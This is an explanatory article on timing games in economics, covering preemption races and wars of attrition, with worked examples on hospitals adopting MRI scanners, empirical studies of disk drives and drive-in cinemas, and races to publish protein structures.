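# Timing games in technology deployment: moving too early to be first, and waiting for a rival to concede

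## What a timing game is

A timing game is a contest in which each player decides only when to take an action set in advance, such as buying a machine, launching a product, publishing a result or leaving a market. Timing games are part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Economists use them to study when firms adopt new technologies, how long price wars last, and why a loss-making company may stay in a shrinking market.

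Most timing games belong to one of two families. In a preemption game, moving first is better than moving second, so each player has a reason to move before the other, often earlier than would suit either of them. In a war of attrition, waiting hurts every player, but whoever holds out longer has the advantage, and the game ends when someone gives way. *Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008) distinguishes the two by whether a player benefits from having more predecessors, as in a war of attrition, or suffers from it, as in a preemption game.

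In game theory, "preemption" means acting before a rival does, as in a preemptive strike. In American law, the word refers to an unrelated doctrine under which federal law overrides state law.

### The two diagrams

Two curves of payoff against time capture most of what matters in a two-player timing game. The leader payoff, L(t), is what a player earns by acting first at date t. The follower payoff, F(t), is what the same player earns if the rival acts first at date t, including the effects of anything the follower does later, such as buying the same machine two years afterward. The payoff from acting together, S(t), is what a player earns if both act at date t.

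Suppose two food vans both want the only pitch outside a football ground. The first to park there keeps it for the day, and the other trades in its usual street. Customers arrive at noon, and the pitch is worth £250 more than the usual street. Each hour parked there before noon costs the owner £25 in lost sleep and boredom. Measured against a day in the usual street, the follower's payoff, F, is always zero. The leader's payoff, L, rises from zero for arriving at 2 a.m. (ten idle hours, £250) to £200 at 10 a.m. and £250 at noon. If both vans arrive together, they block each other and lose the day's trade, so the payoff from moving simultaneously, S, is below both L and F.

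L is above F after 2 a.m., so this is a preemption game. Without a rival, either owner would arrive at noon. But if one plans to arrive at noon, the other can take the pitch at 11:45. The first owner foresees this and comes at 11:30 instead. The same reasoning keeps moving the arrival time earlier until 2 a.m., when taking the pitch is worth no more than losing it.

In the other diagram, F lies above L. Two cars meet head-on in a single-track lane, and one of them must reverse to a passing place. Suppose that reversing costs either driver the equivalent of £2 and that each minute of standing still costs each of them 50p. After four minutes, the driver who gives way is £4 down and the other is £2 down. Both curves slope downwards, with F always £2 above L. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) defines the war of attrition by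 three such conditions: following is better than leading, following is better than tying, and the leader's payoff falls over time. Each player wants to wait if the other is about to move, but a player who must move first would rather do it early than late.

### Rent, and moves that nobody can take back

The extra £250 that the pitch brings compared with the usual street is a rent, meaning profit beyond what the owner needed to turn up for work. An owner who arrives at 2 a.m. uses up that rent by waiting ten hours in a car park, and customers don't get cheaper food in return. Economists call this rent dissipation. Whether society loses as well as the players depends on who else benefits from the early move. If there had been hungry people outside the ground at 3 a.m., the loss to society would be less clear.

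At 2 a.m. the winner and the loser also end up equally well off. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved the corresponding result for two firms choosing when to adopt a new technology, and showed that it does not generally hold for more than two. They also found that if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms can adopt late, so a leader's advantage does not always set off a race.

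All this assumes irreversibility, meaning that a player who has acted cannot go back. An everyday example is telling a secret, which cannot be untold. Standard models treat every move this way. In Park and Smith's model, each player may stop only once and cannot resume. The van example depends heavily on this assumption. If the driver who came at 2 a.m. could easily be persuaded to leave at eleven, the rival would have no reason to stay away, and coming early would bring no advantage.

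### Equilibrium, threats and chance

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own plan. In the lane, if everyone knows the local custom that the driver heading downhill reverses, the downhill driver expects the other to wait and does best to reverse at once. The uphill driver expects this and does best to wait. The opposite custom would work equally well. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson note that any interesting application of their model has an equilibrium in which one player gives way immediately, and theory alone often can't determine which player that is.

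Some equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose the downhill driver reverses only because the other has sworn to stay until midnight, although the other has a train to catch at six. As long as the threat works, the driver who made it never has to carry it out. But if the two were still there at ten to six, the driver with the train would reverse. Subgame perfection rules out such equilibria by requiring each player's plan to remain their best choice at every point the game might reach, including points that no one expects it to reach.

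This is a demanding standard, and real players often fail to behave as it predicts. In the centipede game, two people take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. On the last turn, taking beats passing. The player before, knowing this, should also take, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, back to the first. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, reports that when Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the game in the laboratory, it ended on the first move in only 37 of 662 plays. They could explain the results well by assuming that players saw a small chance of facing an altruist who would never take first. Hendricks applied the idea to firms. If each firm is even slightly unsure whether its rival can innovate or only imitate, both can delay adoption and keep part of the rent that a race would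 have destroyed.

When neither custom nor a believable threat determines who gives way, players usually randomise their timing in equilibrium. Bonatti, in *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, a course at MIT, has two student teams compete for a single presentation slot worth $10 to each. In every round each team either quits or fights, and if both fight, each pays $5 and they play again. Each team should quit if the other is sure to fight, and fight if the other is sure to quit. In equilibrium, each fights with probability 2/3. A team that fights then has a one-in-three chance of gaining $10 and a two-in-three chance of losing $5, so its expected gain is zero, the same as from quitting.

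The one-in-three chance of quitting is the concession rate, the probability per round or per unit of time that a player quits, given that it has not yet done so. The rate depends on future costs and gains, not on fees already paid, so a team still in the contest is as likely to quit in round ten as in round one. Bonatti predicts from this that the chance of settling a patent lawsuit does not depend on how long the suit has already run, which could be checked against court records. The expected gain from entering the fight is zero, because the players together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

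Rasmusen (2014), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, points out that a player's choice need only look random to the opponent, and could in fact depend on the time of day or the temperature, so the theory doesn't require managers to choose at random. Players also randomise outside wars of attrition. According to Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, many games in which players can act at any instant have only equilibria in which players randomise, and preemption games are the leading example.

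### Duels and animal contests

According to Park and Smith, a 1949 conference at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked chiefly for the US Air Force, started the study of duels, from which the theory of timing games grew. The mathematician David Blackwell later recalled the problem that had interested his colleagues there. Two people walk toward each other, each with a gun and one bullet, and must decide when to shoot. Early shots are less accurate, and whoever misses has to keep walking. In his recollection, reproduced in the teaching sheet *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, the group solved the problem in about a day, and Blackwell then thought of making the guns silent. The military purpose is clear in a paper that followed, Bellman and Blackwell's *A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (1949), which studies a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that fires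 back intermittently.

A duel resembles a preemption game, except that shooting first does not guarantee a win (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003, *Continuous-time Games of Timing*). Economists borrowed the distinction between noisy and silent guns from duels. In a noisy game, each player sees at once when the other acts and can respond. In a silent game, players must choose a date without knowing whether the rival has already moved; Park and Smith give film release dates as an example. Many real contests fall in between, because players learn of a rival's action only after a delay, called a detection lag.

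The war of attrition model came from biology. In 1974 the biologist John Maynard Smith published a model of two animals competing for a piece of fallen prey, in which fighting harms both and the first to give up loses. Economists soon applied it to price wars, bargaining and firms leaving declining markets. Bonatti's examples include strikes, lawsuits and the contest between the satellite broadcasters Sky and BSB.

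Most models assume that the players are alike, an assumption inherited from the theory's origin in biology, where two animals of one species are roughly alike. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, object that real contests are usually lopsided, as between Microsoft and Netscape over web browsers or between the United States and its opponents in Vietnam, and ask why the weaker side does not concede at once. The standard model does have trouble with unequal players. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson show that when the contest has a fixed end date, the equilibria with randomised timing generally disappear unless the two sides' payoffs match closely. Agastya and McAfee instead model the contest as a tug of war made up of many battles, in which the weaker side can rationally fight the next one because defeat is still some way off.

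### When one contest is both

A single rivalry can move from one family to the other. Suppose two companies plan to rent out electric scooters in a town with enough customers for only one. Before either has launched, each hurries to be first, because an established service may keep the other company out. If they launch within days of each other, each must then decide when to withdraw, and the company that stays longer gets the town to itself. Each stays despite losing money every month, for the same sort of reason that the student teams kept paying $5. The second phase also affects the first. If the fight to outlast a rival is worth nothing on average, a company that launches at the same time as its rival should expect to lose its launch costs, so S in the launch game is negative.

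A race to be first can also become a waiting game before either firm acts. Hendricks considers a technology that may fail, where the first adopter's experience shows everyone whether it works. If a failed technology would lose money even for a sole adopter, and the gains from preemption are small, each firm prefers that the other try it first, so both delay too long. Steg and Thijssen (2018) find that preemption and attrition can both occur in one investment contest between two firms with uncertain prospects. They add that under uncertainty one cannot simply solve each phase separately and join the solutions.

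Park and Smith's title comes from a case with many players. A radio station gives concert tickets to, say, the seventy-seventh caller. Listeners hold back at first, since early calls are wasted, and then call in a rush. The rush comes before the moment when a lone caller would have the best chance, because everyone tries to call just before the others.

### Four questions

Any real contest over timing can be sorted by asking four things about it.

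- Who gains from moving first? The answer is the gap between L and F, and it may change sign as time passes. Customers won early raise L, while a chance to learn from the leader's mistakes raises F.
- What does waiting cost? For the vans, waiting until noon was a benefit that rivalry destroyed. For the drivers, each minute was a loss. Costs that fall on outsiders, such as the cars queuing behind, appear in neither curve, so the players have no reason of their own to take them into account.
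- What can each side see? This means the rival's move and how soon news of it arrives, and also the rival's costs and abilities, since Hendricks's firms behaved differently once they had doubts about each other.
- Can the move be undone? There are degrees of this. A shop can close again at the price of its fittings and its lease, and a company can recall a product if it can still find the buyers. A published formula is out for good.

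## Hospitals buying MRI scanners: how the fear of coming second brings adoption forward

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners, which picture the inside of the body with a strong magnet and radio waves, spread through American hospitals between 1983 and 1993. A hospital had reason to wait before buying one, because new machines usually get cheaper, but a neighbour that bought first might take its patients. Unlike the food vans, which were competing for a single pitch, two hospitals can both end up with a scanner. The hospital that comes second therefore still has a decision to make, and the analysis starts with that decision.

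### The second buyer's date, then the first's

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, two identical firms can each buy a machine whose price falls over time, and each sees at once when the other has bought. In an invented example, two hospitals each earn 4 a year before either has a scanner, with all amounts in units of $10,000. If one buys, it earns 20 a year and the other loses its patients and earns 0. Once both have scanners, each earns 8. The scanner costs 200 at first, and its price falls continuously at 20% a year. Both hospitals discount the future at 10% a year, so 100 received a year from now is worth about 90 today.

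*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of such models, gives two conditions under which a race is possible, and these profits meet both. A purchase harms the rival, and buying first raises yearly profit by 16 (from 4 to 20), more than the 8 gained by buying second (from 0 to 8).

Once one hospital has bought, the other faces no further threat and can choose the date that suits it. Each year of waiting costs it 8 in profit. Waiting also saves it 30% of the price per year: the 20% price fall, plus 10% interest on money it has not yet spent. It should therefore buy when 30% of the price equals 8, which is when the price has dropped to 26.7, in year 10.1. In general, a buyer free of threat acts when

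(discount rate + rate of price fall) × price = gain in yearly profit.

The first buyer gains 16, so the best price for it to buy at is 53.3, which the scanner reaches in year 6.6. A hospital that was certain of going first would buy then. The present value of its profits minus costs from year 0 onward would be 51.3, and its rival's would be 38.8.

The rival would not accept this. If it bought in year 6.5, the hospital that had planned to buy in year 6.6 would be second and would do best to wait until year 10.1. As with the vans, the date of the first purchase keeps moving earlier until buying first is worth no more than buying second.

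To find that date, compare the two hospitals when the first buys in year t. Both earn 4 a year until t, and both earn 8 a year after 10.1. They differ only in that the first buyer earns 20 a year in between, while the other earns nothing, and in that the first buyer pays more for its scanner. The payoffs L and F are equal when

200(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−1.007)) = 200(e^(−0.3t) − e^(−3.022)).

The left side is the present value of 20 a year from t to 10.1, and the right side is the present value of the extra cost. The earliest solution is t = 2.7, where both sides equal 80.2. The other is t = 10.1, when the lead is zero. Before year 2.7 the scanner is so expensive that each hospital would rather come second.

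So the first purchase happens in year 2.7, at a price of 117, more than double the price in year 6.6. Each hospital is then worth 28.8, an equality known as rent equalisation. One pays a high price to be the only hospital with a scanner for 7.4 years, while the other has no income for those years and then buys cheaply. Both would have been better off if nobody had invented the scanner, since each would then earn 4 a year for ever, which is worth 40. Patients get a scanner almost four years sooner, a benefit that neither hospital's payoff includes.

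Two identical hospitals are equally likely to buy first, but they must not both buy at once. If both bought in year 2.7, each would have a payoff of −19.3. Fudenberg and Tirole dealt with this by developing a new way to represent randomised choices when players can act at any instant. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, use a simpler method. If two firms try to buy at the same moment, a lottery picks one, and the other then decides whether it still wants to buy.

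### Firms that commit to a date

In 1981, four years before Fudenberg and Tirole, the economist Jennifer Reinganum studied much the same firms and found no race to buy first. In her model, each firm chooses its purchase date at the outset and cannot change it. Hoppe notes that this is equivalent to assuming that news of a rival's purchase never arrives. Under this assumption, one of the two hospitals would buy in year 6.6 and the other in year 10.1, and the first would keep its advantage.

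The second hospital accepts this because buying earlier would not help it. If it bought in year 6.5, the other would still buy in year 6.6, as planned. They would share the market almost from the start, and the second hospital would be worth about 33 instead of 38.8. Under Fudenberg and Tirole's assumptions, the same early purchase succeeds because the other hospital sees it and postpones its own. Steg's *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) attributes preemption to the combination of an irreversible purchase and a rival that responds to it rationally.

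| Outcome | First purchase (year) | Second purchase (year) | Value to first buyer | Value to second buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals commit to dates | 6.6 | 10.1 | 51.3 | 38.8 |
| Hospitals race | 2.7 | 10.1 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Both wait and buy together | 13.5 | 13.5 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| Neither ever buys | – | – | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Fudenberg and Tirole's assumption seems to fit scanners better, because a hospital can hardly hide a working one. But a hospital that has ordered its machine and begun building a room for it may be unable to back off, and it then behaves more like one of Reinganum's firms. Scientists who cannot see their rivals' work are also closer to her case.

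### When both can afford to wait

Two hospitals that buy on the same day each go from earning 4 a year to earning 8. Because the gain is only 4, the best joint date is late, in year 13.5, when the scanner costs 13.3. Each hospital would then be worth 46.9, far more than after a race. But with the numbers above this is not an equilibrium, because a hospital that expected the other to wait until year 13.5 could buy in year 6.6 and be worth 51.3.

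If a lone adopter earns 12 a year instead of 20, the best date for adopting first becomes year 10.1. A hospital that adopted then would be worth 44.9, less than the 46.9 it gets by waiting. After year 10.1 adopting first brings no advantage, because the other hospital would follow at once. So each hospital does best to wait if it expects the other to wait, which makes late joint adoption an equilibrium. In this example, that holds as long as a lone adopter earns no more than about 16.4 a year.

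The arrangement holds because the other hospital would catch up quickly. A hospital left behind has lost its original 4 a year, so it gains 8 by buying and does so in year 10.1, well before the joint date of 13.5. A hospital that buys early therefore gets only a short lead. In *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015), the condition is that the L and F curves have already merged when they reach their highest point, so there is no lead left to gain.

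When a lone adopter earns 12, a race is still an equilibrium, in which the first hospital buys in year 6.5 and each hospital is worth 38.5. Steg suggests that equilibria that are better for both firms may be more plausible, and in this example a hospital risks little by trusting its rival to wait. If it waits and the rival buys in year 8, it is worth 41.5, against the 43.2 it could have had by buying first. If both wait, each is worth 46.9. Still, nothing in the model makes both hospitals expect the same outcome, and a hospital that expects a race does best to join it.

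### Three or more buyers

With two firms, the first purchase leaves one firm with a simple decision, but with three it leaves two firms competing with each other. Their contest may have more than one equilibrium, such as a quick race or a long joint wait, and the first buyer's payoff depends on which equilibrium follows. Suppose the other two would wait if the first purchase came in year 5, but would race if it came slightly earlier. A firm that bought just before year 5 to be first would then give up most of its time alone in the market, so no firm would do it, and the first buyer could earn more than the others. The argument that equalised the two hospitals' payoffs therefore fails with three firms.

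Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler found that rents are again equal, for any number of firms, if a firm's profit before it buys does not depend on how many others have bought. Each later contest then has only one outcome. The same condition rules out late joint adoption. If a hospital without a scanner went on earning 4 a year after its rival bought, it would gain only 4 by following, and would wait until year 13.5. That is also the best joint date, so a hospital that bought earlier would be the only one with a scanner for years. Equal rents also require the machine to be too expensive for anyone at the start. Otherwise some firms could buy on the first day and keep their advantage, since nobody can buy earlier.

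The condition fits firms entering a new market, where a firm that has not entered earns nothing whether or not a rival has. It fits hospitals less well if a neighbouring hospital's scanner draws away patients who would have come to them for other care.

Even where rents are equal, a third firm changes the timing, and stronger competition to be second can delay the first purchase. In one of Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's examples, a lone adopter earns 440 a year, two adopters earn 300 each, and three earn 150 each. When the example is solved with their price path, the third firm buys in year 15.9. Firms earn so much more by being second than third that competition for second place brings the second purchase forward to year 11.0. A first buyer facing no threat would choose year 11.4, so no firm wants to buy before 11.0, and the first two buy at the same moment. If two adopters earn only 240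 each, competition for second place is weaker and the second purchase comes in year 12.4. The first buyer is then alone in the market long enough that firms compete to be first, which moves the first purchase to year 10.5.

### What the hospital data show

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Schmidt-Dengler, 2006) applied a timing game of this kind to MRI. Schmidt-Dengler estimated the model's profits and costs from panel data on US hospitals, using differences in when they bought, how many competitors they had and local demand. A hospital with no competitor nearby can buy on the date that suits it, so its timing reflects costs and demand. The timing of purchases by hospitals with competitors nearby then helps show how rivalry affects adoption.

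Schmidt-Dengler next used the estimated model to simulate purchases under other conditions and to split the effect of competition into business stealing and preemption. Business stealing makes a scanner worth more to the hospital that buys it than to the hospitals as a group, because the buyer wins patients from its neighbours. Competition substantially changed both purchase dates and the hospitals' payoffs. Most of the change came from business stealing, and preemption accounted for a "significant but small share."

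The invented example can be split in a similar way. A single owner of both hospitals would buy one scanner, in year 8.0, and never a second, because one scanner brings in 20 a year in total and two bring in only 16. The hospitals' combined value would be 115.8. Two rival hospitals that commit to dates buy in years 6.6 and 10.1, and their combined value is 90.1. If they race, the first purchase comes in year 2.7 and the combined value falls to 57.7. Business stealing therefore moves the first purchase forward by 1.4 years, adds a second scanner and lowers the combined value by 25.7. Preemption moves the first purchase forward by another 3.9 years and lowers the value by a further 32.4. Among the real hospitals, business stealing had the larger effect, so the example exaggerates preemption, either because its prize for being first is too large or because real hospitals could not respond to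 each other so freely.

Insurers also affected how quickly hospitals adopted MRI. *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* compares areas by the market share of health maintenance organisations, insurers that manage which care their members receive. MRI spread more slowly through hospitals where that share grew more, and areas with a lot of managed care also had much lower rates of MRI use. These insurers can delay a purchase by making it less profitable, even when no rival is involved.

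### Disk drives and drive-in cinemas

Preemption was stronger among makers of hard disk drives, but cannibalisation outweighed it. Each new drive an established firm sold partly replaced a sale of its older drives, which gave it a reason to hold back that newcomers lacked. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, using a panel of the world's manufacturers built from annual trade reports. Across five generations of drives, only about half of the established firms moved to a new size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

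Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between old and new drives. Igami then used that estimate, and an assumption about how the firms competed, to calculate production costs and yearly profits for any number of firms in the market. Finally, Igami searched for the one-off adoption costs that best explained when firms actually adopted, entered or left. The estimated cost for established firms was less than half that for newcomers, although the newcomers' figure includes the cost of setting up in business.

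To measure preemption, Igami simulated the industry's history with firms that took the number of rivals as given instead of trying to influence it. The average difference between newcomers and established firms in the share that had adopted grew from 10.3 to 16.5 percentage points, so fear of rivals had been pushing established firms to adopt sooner. When firms did react to each other, an established firm's chance of adopting in a given year rose to a peak of 37% around 1988 and then fell to 1%, because by then a dozen firms were making the new drives and a thirteenth could not expect to profit. Removing cannibalisation instead halved the gap. The final version of the paper, Igami (2017), attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalisation.

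Igami also estimated how the rush affected total welfare. In one simulation, only firms that adopted in the first year could ever make the new drives, and everyone knew this in advance. Consumers lost 14% of their benefit up to 1998, but the industry spent 65% less on adoption, and total welfare was 0.5% higher. Much of the spending on adoption had duplicated other firms' spending. The result depended heavily on timing. In another simulation, a court unexpectedly gave one firm a monopoly in 1988, after most of the others had already paid to adopt, and welfare fell by 48%.

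*Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (Gil, Houde and colleagues, 2021) tests for preemption among American drive-in cinemas. In theory, preemption should matter most in mid-sized markets, where a cinema owner is least sure whether a competitor will come, and early entry between 1945 and 1957 followed that pattern. In the estimated model, strategic motives raised the number of early entrants in these markets by up to 50%, or 40% in the version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, but did not change the long-run number of cinemas. Despite this large effect on entry dates, entry costs rose by 5% on average and firms' expected value fell by only 1%. In the invented hospital example, by contrast, racing costs the pair more than a third of their value.

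Simpler comparisons give mixed evidence of preemption. Hoppe's survey cites a study by David Genesove of American newspapers deciding whether to adopt offset presses in the 1960s. Where one of a town's two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt, which Hoppe reads as evidence of preemption. But a town that has just lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest in a new press. Hoppe also cites a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, which found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption affected when it adopted.

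### What purchase dates cannot reveal

None of these researchers observed fear of a rival directly. Each estimate of preemption is the difference between what happened and a simulated history without preemption, so it depends on the model. In the hospital example, suppose an economist knows the scanner's price path and the discount rate, and sees purchases in years 2.7 and 10.1. Those purchases imply that the first buyer gained 16 a year if the economist assumes the hospitals raced, but 35.2 a year, with no preemption at all, if the economist assumes they committed to dates. Only outside information can show which assumption is right, such as data on profits or on hospitals that have no rivals but are otherwise similar.

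When the game has several equilibria, a researcher who knew the profits and costs exactly still could not tell from them when hospitals would buy. If a lone adopter earns 12, the same hospitals could be in an equilibrium with a first purchase in year 6.5 or one with a joint purchase in year 13.5. The researcher has to assume which equilibrium the players were in, or build a model that has only one. Igami combined the two approaches. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that an early study of competition between hospitals, by Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town, used a method that did not account for multiple equilibria.

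Researchers usually also assume the discount rate, because it can rarely be estimated from purchase data. Igami set the value of next year's profit at 88% of this year's, and reports that Schmidt-Dengler used 94% for hospitals. This matters because a more patient hospital buys earlier even without a rival. In the example, lowering the discount rate from 10% to 6% moves the unthreatened first purchase from year 6.6 to year 5.9. Igami's estimates of adoption costs also lack standard errors, so their precision is hard to judge. The "no preemption" simulation, as Igami acknowledges, removed all strategic reactions between firms, so some of the effect may come from other motives.

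When one purchase quickly follows another, the cause can be equally hard to identify. Researchers who saw this pattern among buyers of machine tools, cash machines and supermarket scanners attributed it to firms learning from each other or to similar spillovers. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's three-firm example produces the same pattern through preemption alone, without any learning. Records that give only the year of purchase make the cause even harder to identify, because two purchases in the same year could be simultaneous or eleven months apart.

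Another difficulty is that many hospitals are not trying to maximise profit. Gowrisankaran and Town modelled non-profit hospitals as caring about patients' benefit as well as their own income. Such a hospital might buy a scanner early because its patients need one, but a researcher whose model assumes that hospitals care only about money would attribute the early purchase to high profits or rivalry.

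## Researchers publishing protein structures: racing against rivals one cannot see

Hospitals can see each other's scanners, but scientists competing to publish the same discovery usually cannot see each other's work until one of them publishes, and they often do not know whether they have a rival at all. Economists have measured such a race closely in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The simplest model of a race against an unseen rival is the silent duel.

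### Noisy and silent duels

In this version of the duel, each player has one bullet, and a shot fired at date t hits with probability t, for t from 0 to 1. A player who hits the rival scores 1 and the rival scores −1. If both miss, both score 0.

In the noisy duel, a player who hears the rival miss can wait until date 1, when a shot is certain to hit. Firing first at date t therefore wins with probability t and loses otherwise, so its expected value is t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1. Letting the rival fire first at date t has an expected value of 1 − 2t. The two are equal at t = 1/2, so both players fire then.

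Like the firms in Reinganum's model that commit to purchase dates, the players in a silent duel cannot react to each other. A player who was sure to fire at 1/2 would lose on average to a rival who fired just before, so in equilibrium each player fires at a random date between 1/3 and 1. The density at date t is 1/(4t³), which makes the earliest dates 27 times as likely as the latest.

This density leaves the rival indifferent between all dates from 1/3 to 1. Suppose the rival fires at date x. If only one of the two shots is on target, it wins whether it came first or second. The order matters only when both are on target, and then the earlier shot wins. The rival's expected score is therefore

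x − 1/2 + x(A − B).

Here 1/2 is the opponent's average accuracy, A is the part of that average from shots after x, and B is the part from shots before x. With the density above, A = 1/(4x) − 1/4 and B = 3/4 − 1/(4x), so the last term equals 1/2 − x and the score is zero for every x from 1/3 to 1. Before 1/3, all the opponent's shots are still to come and the score is 3x/2 − 1/2, which is negative.

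The average date of a shot is still 1/2, so in this example secrecy spreads out the dates without making them earlier on average. But five shots in eight come before 1/2, and the earlier of the two rivals' shots comes at 5/12 on average.

### Doubts about the rival

Unlike duellists who know how accurate each other's shots would be, researchers often don't know how far a rival has got. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model two firms working on the same kind of invention. Each firm's results improve in random jumps that only that firm observes, and either firm can end the race by patenting what it has. In the equilibria they study, a firm patents once its results pass a threshold, which falls over time because each firm increasingly fears that the other is about to patent.

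If both firms could see each other's results, the race would be shorter. Each would patent a weaker invention for fear that the other would patent first, which would lead the other to patent a weaker one still. Secrecy breaks this cycle because neither firm knows whether its rival is close to patenting. Even so, when each firm's payoff depends only on its own results, both stop their research earlier than they would if they cooperated.

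Catherine Bobtcheff and Thomas Mariotti studied a player who is unsure whether a rival exists. Matsushima's *Recurrent Preemption Games* (2020) gives a version that can be solved by hand. The value of a project grows from 0 at date 0 to 1 at date 1, and whoever acts first gets its current value while the other gets nothing. If two players are certain the other exists, both act at date 0 and earn nothing. If each thinks there is a 10% chance of having no rival, waiting until date 1 gives an expected payoff of 0.1, so nobody acts before date 0.1, and each picks a random date between 0.1 and 1. The average date is 0.26. If the chance of having no rival is 50%, the average is 0.69. A player's expected payoff always equals the probability of being alone.

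Hendricks studied firms that do not know whether a rival can adopt first or can only imitate, so a firm that waits can gain a reputation as an imitator. Without this doubt, the two hospitals race to buy a scanner in year 2.7. With it, a hospital that has not bought by then looks like an imitator. Its neighbour, believing itself safe, would wait until year 6.6, the best date for a first buyer who faces no threat from a rival. A hospital that can buy first therefore gains by acting as if it cannot. In equilibrium, both wait beyond year 2.7 and then buy at random dates up to year 6.6.

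This can save only a small part of the rent. With the hospital figures, a 10% chance of facing an imitator delays the earliest purchase only from year 2.7 to year 3.0. It raises the value of a hospital that is able to buy first from 28.8 to 32.9, which recovers about a quarter of the value lost by racing instead of committing to dates. The delay is longer when the first buyer's advantage grows slowly, and it disappears as the chance of an imitator shrinks towards zero.

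### A laboratory test

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea's *Preemption Games* (2008) tested preemption with private information on 72 subjects. The value of an investment moved up or down by 3% five times a second, with a slight upward drift, and the opportunity could disappear at any moment. The first to invest received the current value minus a private cost, drawn at random between 50 and 80, and the others received nothing. Subjects played ten rounds alone and then 25 rounds in groups of three that changed each round, for a total of 600 contests.

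In theory, a lone investor should wait until the value reaches 1.5 or 1.8 times the cost, depending on the drift and the risk of disappearance that the experimenters set. For a cost of 65, the threshold is 97.5 or 117. In a group of three, the equilibrium threshold is slightly below (2 × cost + 80)/3, or about 70 for the same investor. Competition should therefore reduce this investor's profit from at least 32 to about 5, and the drift and the risk of disappearance should hardly matter.

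The subjects largely behaved as the theory predicts. In groups of three they invested at much lower values than when alone, the settings affected them only when they were alone, and the investor with the lowest cost usually moved first. The published version, *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010), describes the effect of competition on investment values as "drastic". The details of the theory fit less well. In equilibrium, an investor's markup shrinks as the cost rises, but subjects may have added much the same markup whatever their cost. This reduced their earnings only a little, leaving them close to the predicted level.

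Players of the centipede game, by contrast, rarely stopped as early as theory predicts. One likely reason for the difference is that the prediction is less extreme when investors' costs are private. An investor with a low cost can wait a little, so the equilibrium doesn't require anyone to act at the first opportunity.

### Measuring a protein's importance

To find a protein's structure, scientists usually grow crystals of it, fire X-rays at them, and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. With more time, they can grow better crystals and improve the fit. Journals require scientists to deposit the finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps it hidden from competitors until around publication.

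Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to study how competition affects quality. In their model, two scientists may be working on the same protein, and neither learns anything about the other until one publishes. Working longer improves the structure but raises the risk of coming second. Scientists also try harder to get started on important proteins, so those have the most competitors. The model therefore predicts that scientists rush most on the most important proteins.

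Testing this requires a measure of importance that doesn't depend on how well the work turned out. Hill and Stein used what a scientist could have known at the start: the type of protein, the organism and gene it comes from, and the number of earlier papers about it. From more than 4,000 such variables, they used a statistical procedure to select those that best predicted how often other scientists would cite the paper in its first three years. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but the scientists' own forecasts must have been uncertain too.

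The archive's software calculates or checks three indicators of quality, which scientists cannot inflate: the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, how well the model fits data held back for testing, and the share of implausible angles between atoms. The archive also records the dates of the X-ray session and the deposit. The time between them shows how long the scientists spent on the later stages, but not on growing the crystals. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams had each deposited the same or a very similar protein before the winner's structure became public.

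They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th, among 16,215 structures from ordinary laboratories.

- Races were 3.8 percentage points more common for the important proteins, against a base of about 6%.
- Scientists finished the important proteins about two and a half months sooner, out of roughly 1.8 years.
- The quality of the important structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

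Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, which suggests that the gap does not arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. The gap was still about half a standard deviation when Hill and Stein compared structures from the same senior scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins cannot explain all of it. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

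### Groups that do not compete for priority

Hill and Stein found a better test of whether competition lowers quality by looking at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories, so they have less reason to fear a rival. If structures of important proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to work on, the groups' structures should suffer as much as anyone's.

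As importance rose between the same two levels, the quality of structures fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in structural genomics groups and by 0.65 in ordinary laboratories. For the least important proteins, the two produced structures of about the same quality. The structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins than on less important ones, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. Hill and Stein attribute the differences to competition, which they estimate lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens projects by over four months.

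They regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate, because some members of these groups may also care about publishing first. It could be too high, however, if the groups gave up on important proteins that proved difficult while ordinary laboratories persisted. The adjustments for size would not fully reveal this, since a small protein can also be hard to crystallise.

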